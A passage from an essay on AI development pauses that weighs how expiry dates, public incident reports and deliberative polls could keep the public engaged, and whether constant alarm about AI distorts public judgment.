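The public didn't always know whether a pause was in force. OpenAI's pause had already ended by the middle of October, but the company took about three weeks to announce the restart.

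The summer and September pauses also coincided with incidents, a researcher's resignation, the White House accord and an election campaign. Any of these could have kept interest in AI high, and a fall in interest after 3 November could be due to the end of the election.

Anthropic's delay is a somewhat better test because it began after the election and no incident prompted it. But it covers only one company and may last just six weeks, including Christmas and New Year, when many people follow the news less. A useful test would need a pause of at least several months, and researchers would have to account for accidents and other news.

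### Ways to keep people engaged

An expiry date gives people a reason to return to a subject, but it can help opponents of a pause. Suppose a pause ends automatically after a year unless Congress renews it. Companies that want to restart only have to wait, while supporters have to persuade a majority to vote for the pause again. If a war dominates the news when renewal is due, the pause may lapse.

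Congress could reverse the default so that the pause continues unless legislators vote to end it. Companies would then have to argue in public that they were ready to restart. This would protect the pause better, but neglect could make the pause permanent. A fair compromise might be to require a published safety report and a hearing about three months before the date, followed by a mandatory vote.

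Incident reports would give people news to follow between votes. In June, Amodei proposed that companies promptly report safety incidents involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or AI research that could make those risks worse. By November, he also wanted companies to report serious incidents publicly and to assess risks before each new training round, according to UA.News. Public reports would let journalists cover incidents without waiting for a leak or an accident too big to hide.

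Such reports work only if they are honest and people read them. According to thezvi, the reports leading companies already publish often contain embarrassing and alarming details, but he doubts the law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He also says embedded evaluators haven't received quite the access companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

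A regulator that published reports of 200 minor incidents every month would probably bore people. It could put most reports in a searchable database and issue public warnings only for serious incidents. It should also publish how much testing evaluators did, since the number of reports could double only because testing did.

Organised public discussion could help people reach an informed opinion, which more news may not do. A government could hold a deliberative poll shortly before it decides whether to extend a pause, so that participants' new views don't fade first. It should also promise to explain publicly any decision that goes against those views. Otherwise people may suspect, as many did in Britain's GM debate, that the government has already decided.

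The few hundred participants in a scheduled discussion can't keep a whole country interested, but their disagreements would give reporters a story about ordinary people who face a real choice and have to reach a decision. Of the three measures, scheduled discussion seems best for producing informed opinion, while incident reports would do more for everyday attention. An expiry date does little for either unless something useful happens before it.

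### Whether constant alarm harms judgment

Keeping people engaged by keeping them frightened could do harm. If campaigners treated every AI accident as a sign of approaching extinction, people might have stopped listening by the time a serious one happened, just as residents would soon ignore a flood siren that sounded every week. Frightened people may also accept the first law that politicians offer, even if it does little, or support a race with China because it looks like decisive action.

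This objection is plausible but easy to exaggerate. British concern about climate change stayed fairly steady during the pandemic, despite years of warnings. There is also no direct evidence that public warnings about AI have made people's judgment worse. The warnings could also be correct, and if campaigners kept quiet about a real danger to avoid tiring people, the public would be less able to judge it.

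The objection is a good reason not to measure success by fear, because people can be engaged without being alarmed. A nurse who reads two reports a year about AI safety and discusses them before a vote may judge the issue better than someone who watches frightening videos about AI every night. Campaigners could also say in advance what evidence would make them less worried, which would make them easier to believe when they said the danger had grown.
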